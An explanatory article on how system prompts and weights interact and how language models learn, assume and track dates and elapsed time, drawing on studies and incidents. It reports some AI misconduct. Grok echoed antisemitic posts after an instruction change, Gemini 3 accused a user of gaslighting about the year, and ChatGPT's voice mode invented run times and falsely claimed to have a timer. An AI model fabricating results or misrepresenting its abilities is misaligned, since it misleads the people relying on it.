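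Companies can also move a rule between the prompt and the weights. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 included a rule against using the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) reports that the prompt for 4.7 no longer has this rule, presumably because the new model no longer overused those words. The prompt for Fable 5.1, a different model, has the same rule.

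### The two Grok incidents

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people on X asked it about other subjects. xAI said that someone had changed its prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised stricter review of prompt changes and began publishing Grok's prompts.

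In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to the software that supplies the bot's input, which had been live for 16 hours, and said the update was independent of the underlying language model. Old code had restored some discarded instructions, including not to fear offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. xAI said these instructions led Grok to echo extremist posts in the same threads. The company said it found the responsible lines by experimenting with the instructions.

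Both accounts fit what is known about prompts. The behaviour appeared suddenly and stopped soon after xAI reversed the changes, and no one can retrain and replace a large model in a few hours. But the evidence for the exact cause comes from xAI, which had reason to prefer an explanation that didn't blame its model. The prompt that xAI had published in July also included a line instructing Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted that line on July 8 but later blamed different ones. Outsiders couldn't rerun the bot with each line removed in turn, and xAI may have changed filters or other software at the same time.

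A prompt also can't be the whole cause. The same instructions might have produced rude jokes or a refusal from another company's model. The July instructions made certain replies more likely, but Grok's weights determined which replies it could give and how easily the instructions could produce them.

### What an instruction can't do

An instruction changes the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, so it usually makes unwanted output rarer without making it impossible. Suppose a reply has 100 places where the word "genuinely" might appear, and the model gives it a probability of 1% at each. The chance that the word appears at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If an instruction lowers the word's score by 4.6 each time and leaves the other scores unchanged, its odds at each place fall by a factor of about 100 (e^4.6 ≈ 100), and the chance for the whole reply drops to about 1%. An operator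 with a million replies a day would still see the word in about 10,000 of them.

If an operator needs a guarantee, ordinary software has to supply it. A program can search each reply for a banned word before the user sees it, or require a person to approve a refund. Such checks work whether or not the model follows its instructions, though a word filter won't catch the same idea in other words.

An instruction also can't supply an ability that the weights lack. "Reply in French" works because the model learned French in training. Telling a model that it is an expert accountant may lead it to use accounting terms and check its sums, which can improve the answer, but the model must already have the skill. Longer instructions can add facts, procedures and worked examples, though models don't always learn from these.

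The rule about lyrics depends on the weights in the same way. It restrains a model from reciting songs it has memorised, but deleting the rule would not let the model recite a song it had never learned. To apply the exception for works published before 1929, Claude has to know when a work was published, and Anthropic can't put every publication date in the prompt. Anthropic therefore tells Claude to decline when it is unsure, so Claude will sometimes refuse to reproduce a poem that anyone is free to copy.

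## How a model knows today's date

A model can't learn today's date in training, but Anthropic can put it in Claude's prompt. Many ordinary questions depend on the date. In December 2026, for example, a model that uses 2024 as the current year will calculate that a museum opened in 1926 is 98 years old instead of 100.

The weights give a model only a rough idea of the date. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Today must be later than the cutoff, but the weights can't show how much later, because they are the same on the day of release and two years afterwards.

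### Why a cutoff is not a sharp line

People keep writing about an event for years. Suppose they publish 100 web pages about an event in the month it happens and 20 more in each later month (the figures are invented). If a developer gathers its training data at the end of that first month, the model gets 100 pages about the event, but 580 about a similar event two years earlier. The model therefore learns less about the last months before its cutoff and can easily place that cutoff too early.

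van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, counted the years in the training data of OLMo 2, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The data ran to December 2023. Yet in phrases such as "In 2015", the most common year was 2008 in the first stage of training and 2010 in the second.

A model's knowledge of a particular resource can end well before the cutoff date its developer reports. *Dated Data* (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date when that knowledge actually ends. The two dates differ partly because a collection of web pages from one year contains many older pages, and partly because developers fail to remove all the duplicates. A model with an advertised cutoff of 2023 might therefore answer a tax question with the rules for 2022.

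*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested where models' knowledge ends, using 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could reliably have answered in advance. One question was who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. Another model scored the answers, and a statistical procedure searched for dates at which the scores suddenly dropped.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Drops in score | Questions declined after the last drop |
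|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |

Grok-4's scores dropped near its stated cutoff, but those of gpt-oss dropped ten months before its own. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4's two drops could mark separate stages of training, the later one with less data. But the drop in February 2023 may have another cause. It appears within about a week in models from Anthropic, Google, Mistral and Moonshot, and four companies are unlikely to have finished a stage of training at the same time. They may have used the same collection of web text, or the questions may have become harder at that point.

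Asking a model for its training cutoff is unreliable. Grok-4's answer was November 2023, a year too early, and gpt-oss's was September 2021, almost three years before the cutoff OpenAI states. Early versions of ChatGPT gave the same September 2021 date, and many copies of their replies are on the web, so gpt-oss may have been repeating them.

A model may also decline questions that it could have answered. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), the August 2024 version of GPT-4o gives October 2023 as its cutoff and denies knowing about anything later. In Pęzik and colleagues' test, its scores dropped at the end of October 2023, and it declined 99% of the questions about the period after that. Training a model to decline such questions would produce this result even if its weights contained some information about November. *Pitfalls* notes that a model's knowledge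 can extend a few months past its stated cutoff, and that only its release date firmly limits what the weights can contain.

Stale knowledge does the most harm when a question doesn't seem to be about recent events. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed attention. The model relied on higher American thresholds. It didn't mention that the European Union had set its limit at 15 in February 2024, a few months after the model's probable cutoff, or say that its information might be out of date.

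### The year a model assumes

A model with no date in its context still has to choose between "was" and "will be". Van Adrichem and colleagues used this to find out which year models treat as the present. They gave 13 models sentence openings such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities of past verb forms with those of present and future forms. They took a model's current year to be the first year for which present and future forms were more likely than past forms.

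These were base models, trained to predict text but not to hold conversations. They mostly wrote as if their training data had just ended. The year they treated as current was, on average, within ten months of the end of that data. It was one or two years early for eight models, exact for four and a year late for one.

Asking for the year directly gave much less consistent results. Across ten wordings of the question, the smaller OLMo 2 base model's answers averaged 2011 and varied by about 15 years. After fine-tuning on sample conversations, it answered 2023 every time. To find out why, the researchers altered the fine-tuning data. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which took out all the years, the model settled on 2021. When they instead added 200 to each of those numbers, it answered 2223. The year a chatbot gives when it hasn't been told the date therefore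 depends heavily on the conversations its developer trained it on.

A better guess would allow for the delay between training and use. Claude Opus 4.7 has a cutoff of January 2026 and came out on April 16. Anthropic's Indonesian-language page *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) shows that the company still offered the model in November. If people use it evenly for a year after release, the average conversation takes place in mid-October, eight and a half months after the cutoff. A model with no other information should name a date well past its cutoff and say that it is guessing.

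### How software supplies the date

In practice, the harness usually supplies the date, so the model doesn't have to guess. Open WebUI is a chat interface that people can run on their own servers with any model they choose. Its *Temporal Awareness (Date & Time)* explains that the date never reaches a model on its own. An operator has to put a placeholder in the system prompt, such as CURRENT_DATE in double curly brackets, and the software replaces it with the date before sending the request. If the prompt contains "Today is" followed by the placeholders for the weekday and the date, then on December 5, 2026 the model reads "Today is Saturday, 2026-12-05".

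The replacement can go wrong in ways the model cannot detect. Open WebUI uses the user's local time for chats in a browser, but the server's local time for requests from other programs. If the server runs on Coordinated Universal Time, a request sent from California at 5 p.m. may reach the model with a time of 1 a.m. Only a browser can fill in the time zone, so with requests from other programs the model receives the placeholder's name instead.

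A model can also get the time by calling a tool. Open WebUI offers one tool that returns the current date and time and another that counts back from now. If a user asks for the notes they wrote last Tuesday, the model can have the second tool work out the date and then search the notes for that date. The second tool can't count forwards, so for "next Friday" the model has to get today's date and do the arithmetic itself.

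Search results include dates too, though they give only a lower limit on today's date. If the newest article in the results is from December 3, 2026, today can't be earlier than that, but it could be a month later.

Because this depends on the software, the same model can give the right date in one product and the wrong date in another. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, one user found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct date in Google's consumer app but kept giving the date as May 2024 in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. Another user replied that this was expected because the app has search and other tools that can look up the date. Similarly, the prompt for the Claude apps, which includes the date, doesn't apply when developers use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface.

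### The date in Claude's prompts

Anthropic changed its description of those prompts during 2026. An older copy of its index page says they give Claude up-to-date information "such as the current date", while the newer copy mentions current models and products instead. Anthropic still states the date in the prompts, however. Its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), in a version from November 9, has a placeholder for the date and time, and so does the Opus 4.7 prompt from the same day.

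The date placeholder appears in the prompt's paragraph about the knowledge cutoff. Claude Opus 5's reliable knowledge ends in May 2026, and the prompt instructs it to answer as a well-informed person from that month would when talking to someone from the current date. With both dates, the model can tell how old its information is, but it still doesn't know what happened in between. Anthropic's unpublished versions of the prompt may handle the date differently.

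Anthropic has also used the prompt to supply particular facts. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, stated that Donald Trump was the current president of the United States and was inaugurated on January 20, 2025. Willison explains that without this notice the model would deny that Trump was president. Its training data contained years of text correcting Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election, and a model trained on those corrections can easily treat "Trump is president" as the same false claim. The data contained less text about the new presidency because of the training cutoff, but one sentence in the prompt was enough to outweigh the older material.

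Anthropic dropped the notice for Opus 4.7 two months later. Willison attributes this to the model's January 2026 cutoff, which gave it a full year of text about the new presidency.

The prompt for Claude Opus 5 contains another kind of notice, which states that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and suspended access to both on June 12 to comply with export controls from the US Department of Commerce. The Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Opus 5's training data ends before these events, so it could not have learned about them in training. The prompt tells Claude that it "knows about them only from this notice".

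Without the notice, Opus 5 would have had good reason to doubt a user who brought up the suspension. Willison (2026) says the notice is meant to prevent incorrect answers about the episode. The prompt also tells Claude not to deny that the suspension happened. It tells Claude to search for newer information when it can, because a notice goes out of date as training data does. The notice was in the first published version of the prompt, which Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) dates to July 24, and its wording was the same in November.

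The published prompt of November 9 for Opus 4.7 lists several models that came out long after the model's cutoff, but it doesn't mention the suspension. In a chat without search, Opus 4.7 therefore has no information about the suspension from either its weights or that prompt. If a user asks about it, the model should follow the prompt's general rule, which is to neither confirm nor deny later events that it can't check.

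### When the stated date and the weights disagree

Gemini 3 is the best-known example of a model rejecting the date. On November 17, 2025, the day before its release, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it without an internet connection and told it that the year was 2025. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that the model rejected this, and Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that it accused him of trickery and gaslighting. Once it could look up current information, it accepted the date, apologised and wrote that it was suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock".

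Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives the model's cutoff as January 2025, ten months before the model's release. The model assumed the year was 2024, which was already wrong when Google released it.

Karpathy described a single conversation, but other users had the same problem. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes asking the model to edit a newsletter about recent AI news. In the summary of its reasoning that Google shows users, the model treated the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario" set in 2025. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding tool asked for help with a website, and every reference link the model gave led to a missing page. The model then explained why it took 2026 to be in the future.

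One likely cause is the training text. In text from before 2025, a mention of late 2025 usually belongs to a forecast, a plan or a story, so a model may treat a real message from that time as one of these. A commenter in *Gemini's hypothetical present* wondered whether training against prompt injection, in which hostile text tries to take control of a model, had made Gemini too suspicious of surprising statements. This is a guess, but developers do face a trade-off, because a model that is more suspicious of dates typed by users is harder to mislead but also harder to correct. A model is more likely to accept a date in the system prompt than one in a user's message, because models are trained to give the operator's text more weight.

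Even when a model accepts the date, the effect may not reach everything it writes. Van Adrichem and colleagues put "The current year is" in the system prompt, followed by each of 351 years from 1900 to 2250. They then asked the model for the year and also tested which verb forms it used. The table shows how often each matched the prompt exactly:

| Model | Year the model gave | Year implied by its verbs |
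|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 26% |

Three of these models named the right year every time, yet often used verb forms that fit the year implied by their training. The researchers found a reason for this in OLMo 2, where the choice of verb depends on a consistent process centred on the tokens for the year, much like the recall of a fact, while the answer to "What year is it?" depends on parts of the network that vary with the question's wording. After they edited the weights of the smaller OLMo 2 model to change its verb forms, it still gave 2022 or 2023 when asked for the year.

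The test is severe because most of the target years are far from any real date and a miss by one year counts as a failure. A real prompt usually moves the year by only one or two. The smaller OLMo 2 model's verb tenses matched the prompt when it gave the year as 2029, but implied 2024 when it gave 2041. Still, a model could correctly state that the year is 2026 and then write in a leaflet that the museum's new wing "will open" in 2025.

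### What a precise time costs

A date near the start of a prompt can be expensive, because prompt caching stops at the first token that differs. Suppose the system prompt and tool descriptions take up 10,000 tokens, and the second line gives the current time, including seconds. If reading a token from the cache costs a tenth of the normal price and writing one costs 1.25 times the normal price, the server has to rewrite almost all 10,000 tokens with every request, for the price of about 12,500 ordinary tokens. If the time comes 100 tokens before the end of the 10,000, the server can reuse the first 9,900, and the price falls to that of 1,115 ordinary tokens. In both cases it also has to reprocess the conversation, which comes after the system prompt.

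A date without a time changes only once a day, so it does little harm to caching wherever it appears in the prompt. *System Prompt* (alespignaNT, 2026), an unofficial copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt from February 2026, gives the date on its second line as Friday, February 6, with no time. The newer prompts have a placeholder whose name indicates that it includes a time as well, so its position matters more. Willison noticed that the placeholder appears only once in the Fable 5.1 prompt, a few lines from the end, which he says makes sense for caching.

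Developers can also avoid the problem by stating only the date and letting the model call a tool when it needs the exact time, though this requires an extra request. Another option is to add the time to the latest message. *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that the model accepts a system message after a user's turn, so a developer can add new information with the operator's authority and leave the cached text before it unchanged.

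An automatic date causes a different problem for people who test models. A thread on OpenAI's forum is titled *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*. An evaluation sends the same questions to a model on different days and compares the scores. If the provider inserts the day's date, the input changes, and some answers change with it. For example, if a test written in 2025 asks for the museum's age and expects 99, a model that reads a 2026 date and correctly answers 100 is marked wrong.

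One developer in the thread complained that asking OpenAI to stop had no effect, and posted what appeared to be further text inserted for GPT-5.2, with instructions about tone, length and formatting. Testers could write a fixed date into their own instructions, but the context would then contain two dates, and OpenAI's messages take priority over a developer's. With an open model such as gpt-oss, testers can run the software themselves and set the date line to the same day for every test.

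## Time that passes between messages

Suppose a visitor asks the museum's chatbot how long the queue is. The chatbot calls a tool, gets the result "20 minutes" and passes it on. The visitor then types, "So how long would I have to wait?" A sensible assistant would repeat the figure if this message arrived ten seconds after the answer, but would check the queue again if it arrived ten days later.

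A language model with no date or time in its context can't treat a message sent after ten days differently from the same message sent after ten seconds. No computation for the conversation runs between messages, and the harness sends the model the same tokens after either delay. With the same tokens and weights, the model computes the same probabilities, apart from tiny rounding differences. If it has a 30% chance of calling a tool after ten seconds, it has a 30% chance after ten days.

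After ten days between messages, the provider has probably deleted the key-value cache, but that affects only cost and speed. The provider may also have switched to a newer model, which would change the output probabilities without giving the new model any information about the wait.

A single timestamp can distinguish the two cases. Suppose the tool's result included its own time, 10:00 on December 5, and the harness puts a timestamp at the start of the visitor's next message, either "2026-12-05 10:00:10" or "2026-12-15 10:00:10". The sequences differ by one digit. If the model's weights make use of the timestamp, it can calculate different probabilities from that digit on, perhaps 5% for a new tool call in the first case and 95% in the second. Otherwise, it might give 30% in both.

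A date in the system prompt may not be enough for the model to work out how old earlier messages are. If the harness updates the date with every request, the model reads today's date, December 15, above a transcript of undated messages and has no sign that the queue figure is ten days old. If the harness keeps the original date, the model reads "December 5" and has no sign that any time has passed.

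### Clues in the messages themselves

People often reveal that time has passed without stating it. If the visitor said "good night" in one message and begins the next with "good morning", the model can infer that hours have probably passed. This doesn't contradict the argument, because the greeting adds tokens that a reply after ten seconds would probably lack. But the greeting barely helps the model tell one night from ten, because a visitor is about as likely to write "good morning" after either. If the rest of the message is also the same, the model receives identical input in both cases.

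The length of a message is an even poorer guide to how long the user took, because a user may spend ten minutes composing a single line or paste in a long document within a second. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's operation into a standby state, in which it computes nothing, and an active state, which runs from reading the input to finishing the reply. A model generates tokens at a fairly steady speed, so the length of its reply could serve as a rough clock, but only for the active state.

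Wang's team tested whether models connect length with time. They showed six models 300 pairs of chatbot responses of very different lengths and asked which response in each pair had taken longer to generate. Some prompts included timestamps, and in some of those the timestamps showed that the longer response had taken less time, so the right answer was the shorter one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | No timestamps | Timestamps that agree with length | Timestamps that contradict length | Contradictory timestamps plus token counts |
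|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.8% | 80.9% | 26.8% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 76.8% | 47.7% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8% | 96.6% | 82.5% | 48.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91.3% | 93.5% | 74.0% | 40.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 87.9% | 99.2% | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 91.5% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.1% |

The last two models, which reason before answering, nearly always used the timestamps. The others often relied on text length instead, especially when the prompt drew attention to it with token counts, even though they could have subtracted the start times from the end times.

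Wang and colleagues conclude that language models can perceive the passage of time, which is a generous reading of a test in which the models only had to compare two finished responses. In another test, models gave shorter answers when the user wrote something like "I'm in a big hurry right now". The researchers acknowledge that this may reflect a link between the words "quick" and "brief" in training text. In a third test, models searched a grid for a bomb while the prompt stated the seconds remaining at each step, and some shortened their reasoning as the number fell. In the last two tests, the time pressure reached the models as text.

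### Voice systems and the missing timer

Systems that process sound are a harder test for the argument, although older voice modes fit it well. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode worked in turns. Uberti and Malkani explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that such systems used a small model called a turn detector to decide when the user had finished, and that the much larger language model started work only after that.

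According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the current voice model, released on July 8, processes incoming sound continuously, even while it is speaking, and decides many times per second whether to talk, listen or pause. A silence can therefore be part of its input. If the system passed the model ten pieces of audio per second (an invented figure), ten seconds of silence would add 100 pieces and ten minutes would add 6,000, so the model could in principle tell the two waits apart. However, no audio arrives after the user ends the session, so the model can't distinguish a gap of a day before the next session from a gap of a week unless some text marks the difference.

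OpenAI says the new design helps the model "maintain a better sense of time". A continuous stream of audio contains the information needed to track time, but the model would still have to count thousands of nearly identical pieces of audio and convert the total into minutes.

ChatGPT's previous voice mode became notorious for failing to track time. In a video that spread widely in spring 2026, a TikTok user known as Husk asked it to time him running a mile, and it made up a result. When an interviewer showed the video to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, he called it "a known issue", said the voice model could not start a timer, and estimated "maybe another year before something like that works well", according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year*. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI acknowledges ChatGPT voice model cannot track time* also reported his remarks on April 10, 2026.

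Husk then played Altman's remarks to ChatGPT, which insisted that it did have a timer. When he asked it to time another mile and said almost immediately that he had finished, it gave his time as 7 minutes and 42 seconds. A model with no measurement to draw on will tend to produce a believable number like this one. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT makes this glaring mistake with total confidence* also found that ChatGPT couldn't keep time, and suggested that readers try asking it for a 10-minute baking timer. Gizmodo adds that the text version made up answers when people asked how long a conversation had lasted.

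It is unclear whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. The voice mode that GPT-Live replaced ran on a model from the GPT-4o era, according to Willison (2026), so the failures in the spring reveal little about the current one. But OpenAI's July announcement makes no claim about timers. Neither does its *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), which reports tests of pauses, interruptions and response speed but none of keeping time. OpenAI has since released GPT-Live-1.1, which its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) date to October 15 and describe as having more natural accents.

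A model can use a tool to time a run without having a sense of time. When the runner says "go", the model calls the tool, and the harness records the time as 10:00:00. When the runner says "done", the model calls the tool again, and the harness subtracts the first time from the second and returns "7 minutes 42 seconds", which the model reports to the runner.

ChatGPT's reminders already rely on a schedule of this kind. Software keeps the schedule and starts the model when a task is due. In *ChatGPT just got a feature you'll actually use every day*, Sood (2026) reported in June that paying users could set one-time and repeating tasks, with a limit of three to 15 active tasks depending on the subscription. By late August, free users could have three active tasks, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026).

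### Deciding whether to check again

Timestamps on every message give a chatbot enough information to notice that the museum's queue figure is old. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tests whether models use that information. Its dataset, TicToc, contains 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, from stock prices to facts about planets. In each conversation, the assistant uses a tool to look something up or carry out an action, and the user later asks a question that the earlier result could answer. The model must either answer directly or call the tool again.

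The researchers made three versions of every conversation, identical except for the gap before the last question. In fast-changing scenarios such as a live auction, the gaps averaged three seconds, three minutes and three hours. In slow-changing ones such as an airline's baggage rules, they averaged three minutes, three days and three months. At least five people judged each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 versions for which the judges clearly preferred one choice.

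They scored the models with a normalised alignment rate:

score = ½ × (share of tool calls where people wanted one + share of direct answers where people wanted one)

A model that always calls the tool scores 100% on the first part and 0% on the second, for an average of 50%, the same as random guessing. A model that calls the tool in 70% of the cases where people wanted a call and 45% of those where they didn't scores ½ × (70% + 55%), or 62.5%.

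Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. A score close to this is expected, because the model's input is the same however much time has passed. Suppose people want a direct answer after three seconds and a new check after three hours. If sampling is off, the model makes the same choice both times and gets exactly one of the two right. It can beat 50% only by using the subject as a clue, since people want fresh auction prices more often than fresh facts about planets.

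Even with timestamps, no model scored above 65%. Most called the tool more often both where people wanted a call and where they didn't, whereas good use of the timestamps would have reduced the unwanted calls. They also called the tool more often in longer conversations, even among conversations with similar time gaps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models may treat the number of turns as a sign that information is old.

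Trouble subtracting dates can't explain much of this. In one version the harness did the arithmetic and put text such as "2 minutes passed" in the message. Most models did no better, and the rest improved by at most four percentage points.

The reasoning of six Qwen3 models suggests a simpler explanation, that they seldom took the time into account. Timestamps appeared in only 1% to 3% of their reasoning texts, and general words such as "hour" or "date" in 9% to 16%. Some models also acted against their own reasoning. In a quarter of all cases, the version with 1.7 billion weights decided to answer directly and then called the tool anyway. This was rare in the larger versions.

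Cheng's team added a reminder to the system prompt to be aware of the time elapsed, which had little or no effect. They also tried a longer prompt with example rules for when to check again. It clearly helped the OpenAI reasoning models o3 and o4-mini but did little for most other models.

Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained five small open models on 50 of the scenarios to prefer the choice people had made, then tested them on the other 26. All five improved greatly, so what they learned carried over to new subjects. The largest model they trained this way had 8 billion weights.

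TicToc measures agreement with people, who may be wrong about how quickly a hotel's prices change. GPT-4o also wrote most of the conversations, and the models tested are from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may do better, particularly if developers have trained them for long agent sessions, where this kind of mistake causes serious problems.

### Negotiating against a clock

An assistant can also lose track of time within a conversation. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate a job offer, one as the hiring manager and one as the candidate. The copies had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to agree on salary, holidays and other terms. Each message used up time at 150 words per minute, to imitate speech, and the system prompt explained this rule.

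Two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which then powered ChatGPT, negotiated with each other under a time limit. They closed 12 of 300 deals when given only the total time at the start, and 97 of 300 when every message also showed the seconds remaining. The offers were worth about the same in both conditions and the conversations used about the same number of words, but the agents were much more likely to accept an offer when shown the seconds remaining.

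When the negotiations had a message limit instead of a time limit, the agents closed 98% to 100% of deals, even with only five messages. The timed negotiations without a countdown averaged 6.7 messages, so the agents usually had more than enough turns to reach a deal.

These agents had more information about elapsed time than the museum's chatbot has. Their messages averaged 93 words, which take 37 seconds to speak at 150 words per minute, so about six messages fit within a 240-second limit. An agent could have worked out most of the elapsed time from the transcript, but not the time the model spent generating each message.

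In a follow-up experiment, the researchers replaced the countdown with a note on every message, "Deadline approaching-act with urgency", which didn't give the time left. Agents with this note closed more deals than those with the countdown, which shows that exact numbers weren't essential. Repeating the total time at every turn helped much less. It raised the share of deals from 2.3% to 6.7% for GPT-5.1-chat-latest and from 40.0% to 47.3% for GPT-4.1, and slightly lowered it for GPT-5-mini.

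Sehgal's team also instructed agents to estimate the elapsed and remaining time for themselves before each move. The table shows the share of deals closed:

| Model | Total time given once | Countdown | Agent estimates the time itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 70.3% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7% | 23.7% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 35.3% | 14.3% |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better when told to estimate the time itself than when given an accurate countdown, so it could get useful information from the transcript. The same instruction hurt GPT-5-mini's results. When the researchers removed the speaking delay, GPT-5-mini closed at least 95% of deals without the instruction and only 21% to 60% with it.

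Sehgal and colleagues warn against taking the jump from 12 deals to 97 as proof that models can't track time internally. A countdown supplies information, but it also keeps reminding the agent of the deadline, which may prompt it to start making concessions. The comparison with message limits isn't exact, because under a message limit the agent doesn't have to estimate time and long messages don't use up more of its allowance than short ones. The study had no human negotiators, who might also do badly if they heard the deadline once and had no clock.

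A countdown made a statistically clear difference in five of ten model configurations. Qwen3-8B without reasoning closed about 31% of deals with or without the countdown. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost none in any condition, so its results show little about how time affects it.

### Supplying elapsed time outside the text

Harnesses can omit timestamps from the text, users can type false ones, and models can overlook them in a long context. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) instead tried having software feed the number of seconds since some event directly into the model's internal calculations. Two requests with identical tokens can then produce different probabilities, because the elapsed time is also an input.

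The software first turns the elapsed seconds into 31 numbers. Thirty are sines and cosines that vary at different speeds, some over seconds and some over weeks, and the last is a logarithm that keeps rising. At 35 points in the network, the model then adjusts each entry h in a token's list of numbers:

new h = h + a × (g × h + b)

The values of g and b depend on the elapsed time, and a controls the strength of the adjustment. Training starts with a at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged at first. The researchers trained only added weights, equal to about 0.3% of the total, and left the original weights of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, unchanged.

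Each test item described a situation and offered four actions. For example, a stored copy of some data might be valid for an hour. The right action is to reuse the copy if ten minutes have passed and to refresh it if two hours have passed.

| Model and source of time | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model, no time | 37.3% |
| Original model, timestamp in the text | 37.4% |
| Trained model, no time | 55.1% |
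| Trained model, elapsed time through the separate channel | 93.1% |
| Model trained on timestamps in the text | 98.9% |

When the researchers fed in the elapsed time from a different item, accuracy fell to 33.2%. In about nine out of ten cases where the wrong time called for a different available action, the model chose that action. It was therefore using the elapsed time, but a faulty clock would mislead it. The model was also correct just 51% of the time on problems about waiting for a usage quota to reset, a type that had appeared in its training only in combination with others.

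The separate channel did slightly worse than plain text, and Siavoshian and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Adding the right timestamp to the original model's prompt improved its accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, while training raised accuracy with text timestamps to almost 99%. A harness that adds timestamps therefore gives a model the time but doesn't ensure that the model uses it.

For simple cases, the researchers recommend ordinary code. The museum's harness could discard any queue figure more than five minutes old and call the tool again, so the visitor would get a current answer even from a model that ignores timestamps.

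## How well agents judge the time their own work takes

A harness can time an agent's work exactly, but people often rely on the agent to judge the time itself. If the museum wants an agent to put its catalogue online, the staff might ask how long the job will take, tell the agent to spend two hours on it, or ask afterwards how long it took. Without a clock, the model has to estimate the time from text.

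### From tokens to seconds

An agent writing a catalogue entry of 600 tokens takes 6 seconds on a server that produces 100 tokens a second, and 30 seconds on one that produces 20. The entry is the same either way, so a model that reads it back can't tell from the text whether it took 6 seconds or 30 to write.

Tools add waiting time:

total time = tokens ÷ tokens per second + time spent waiting for tools

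A model might learn a typical speed in training, but the same weights can run at very different speeds. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 through a provider's interface with network delays, and 20 on a consumer graphics card. Some providers also offer one model at several speeds. Wang and colleagues, who proposed that models infer time from the length of text, had to assume a fixed output speed.

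Waiting time is even harder to infer. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, point out that a short piece of reasoning that calls a slow tool can take more time than a longer one that calls fast tools. Typical times also change with each new model. In simulations of office-style computer work, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 75.

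A model could in principle count its tokens, but current models do so only roughly. In *Context Language Models* (2026), researchers gave three models prompts of various lengths and asked how many tokens each contained. For long prompts, the models tended to repeat certain figures, such as 6,200 or 9,800. GPT-5.4 came closest, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low. Estimates improved when a note partway through the prompt stated the count so far, especially if the note came late.

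Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, found that small models judged the length of their own summaries less accurately as the summaries got longer. They then had software insert a running token count at the ends of sentences. For target lengths of 100 to 400 tokens, this cut Llama-3.1-8B's average error from 109 tokens to 34, but Qwen3-4B didn't improve.

Models carry some internal information about their progress. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, used the numbers inside small models to predict how many tokens remained in a reply. For Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems, the predictions were off by 37 tokens on average, compared with 70 for always guessing the median. When another small model wrote "Wait", often a sign that it is about to revise its work, the predicted remainder rose by 73 tokens on average. Shifting Llama's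 internal numbers in the direction that signalled a longer remainder made its replies longer, so the signal can affect what the model writes. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes a similar signal for how far a model has got through its reasoning, though the signal is weaker when the reasoning is long. These signals measure progress through text, so converting them to seconds would require knowing the server's speed.

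### Estimates by 2025 models

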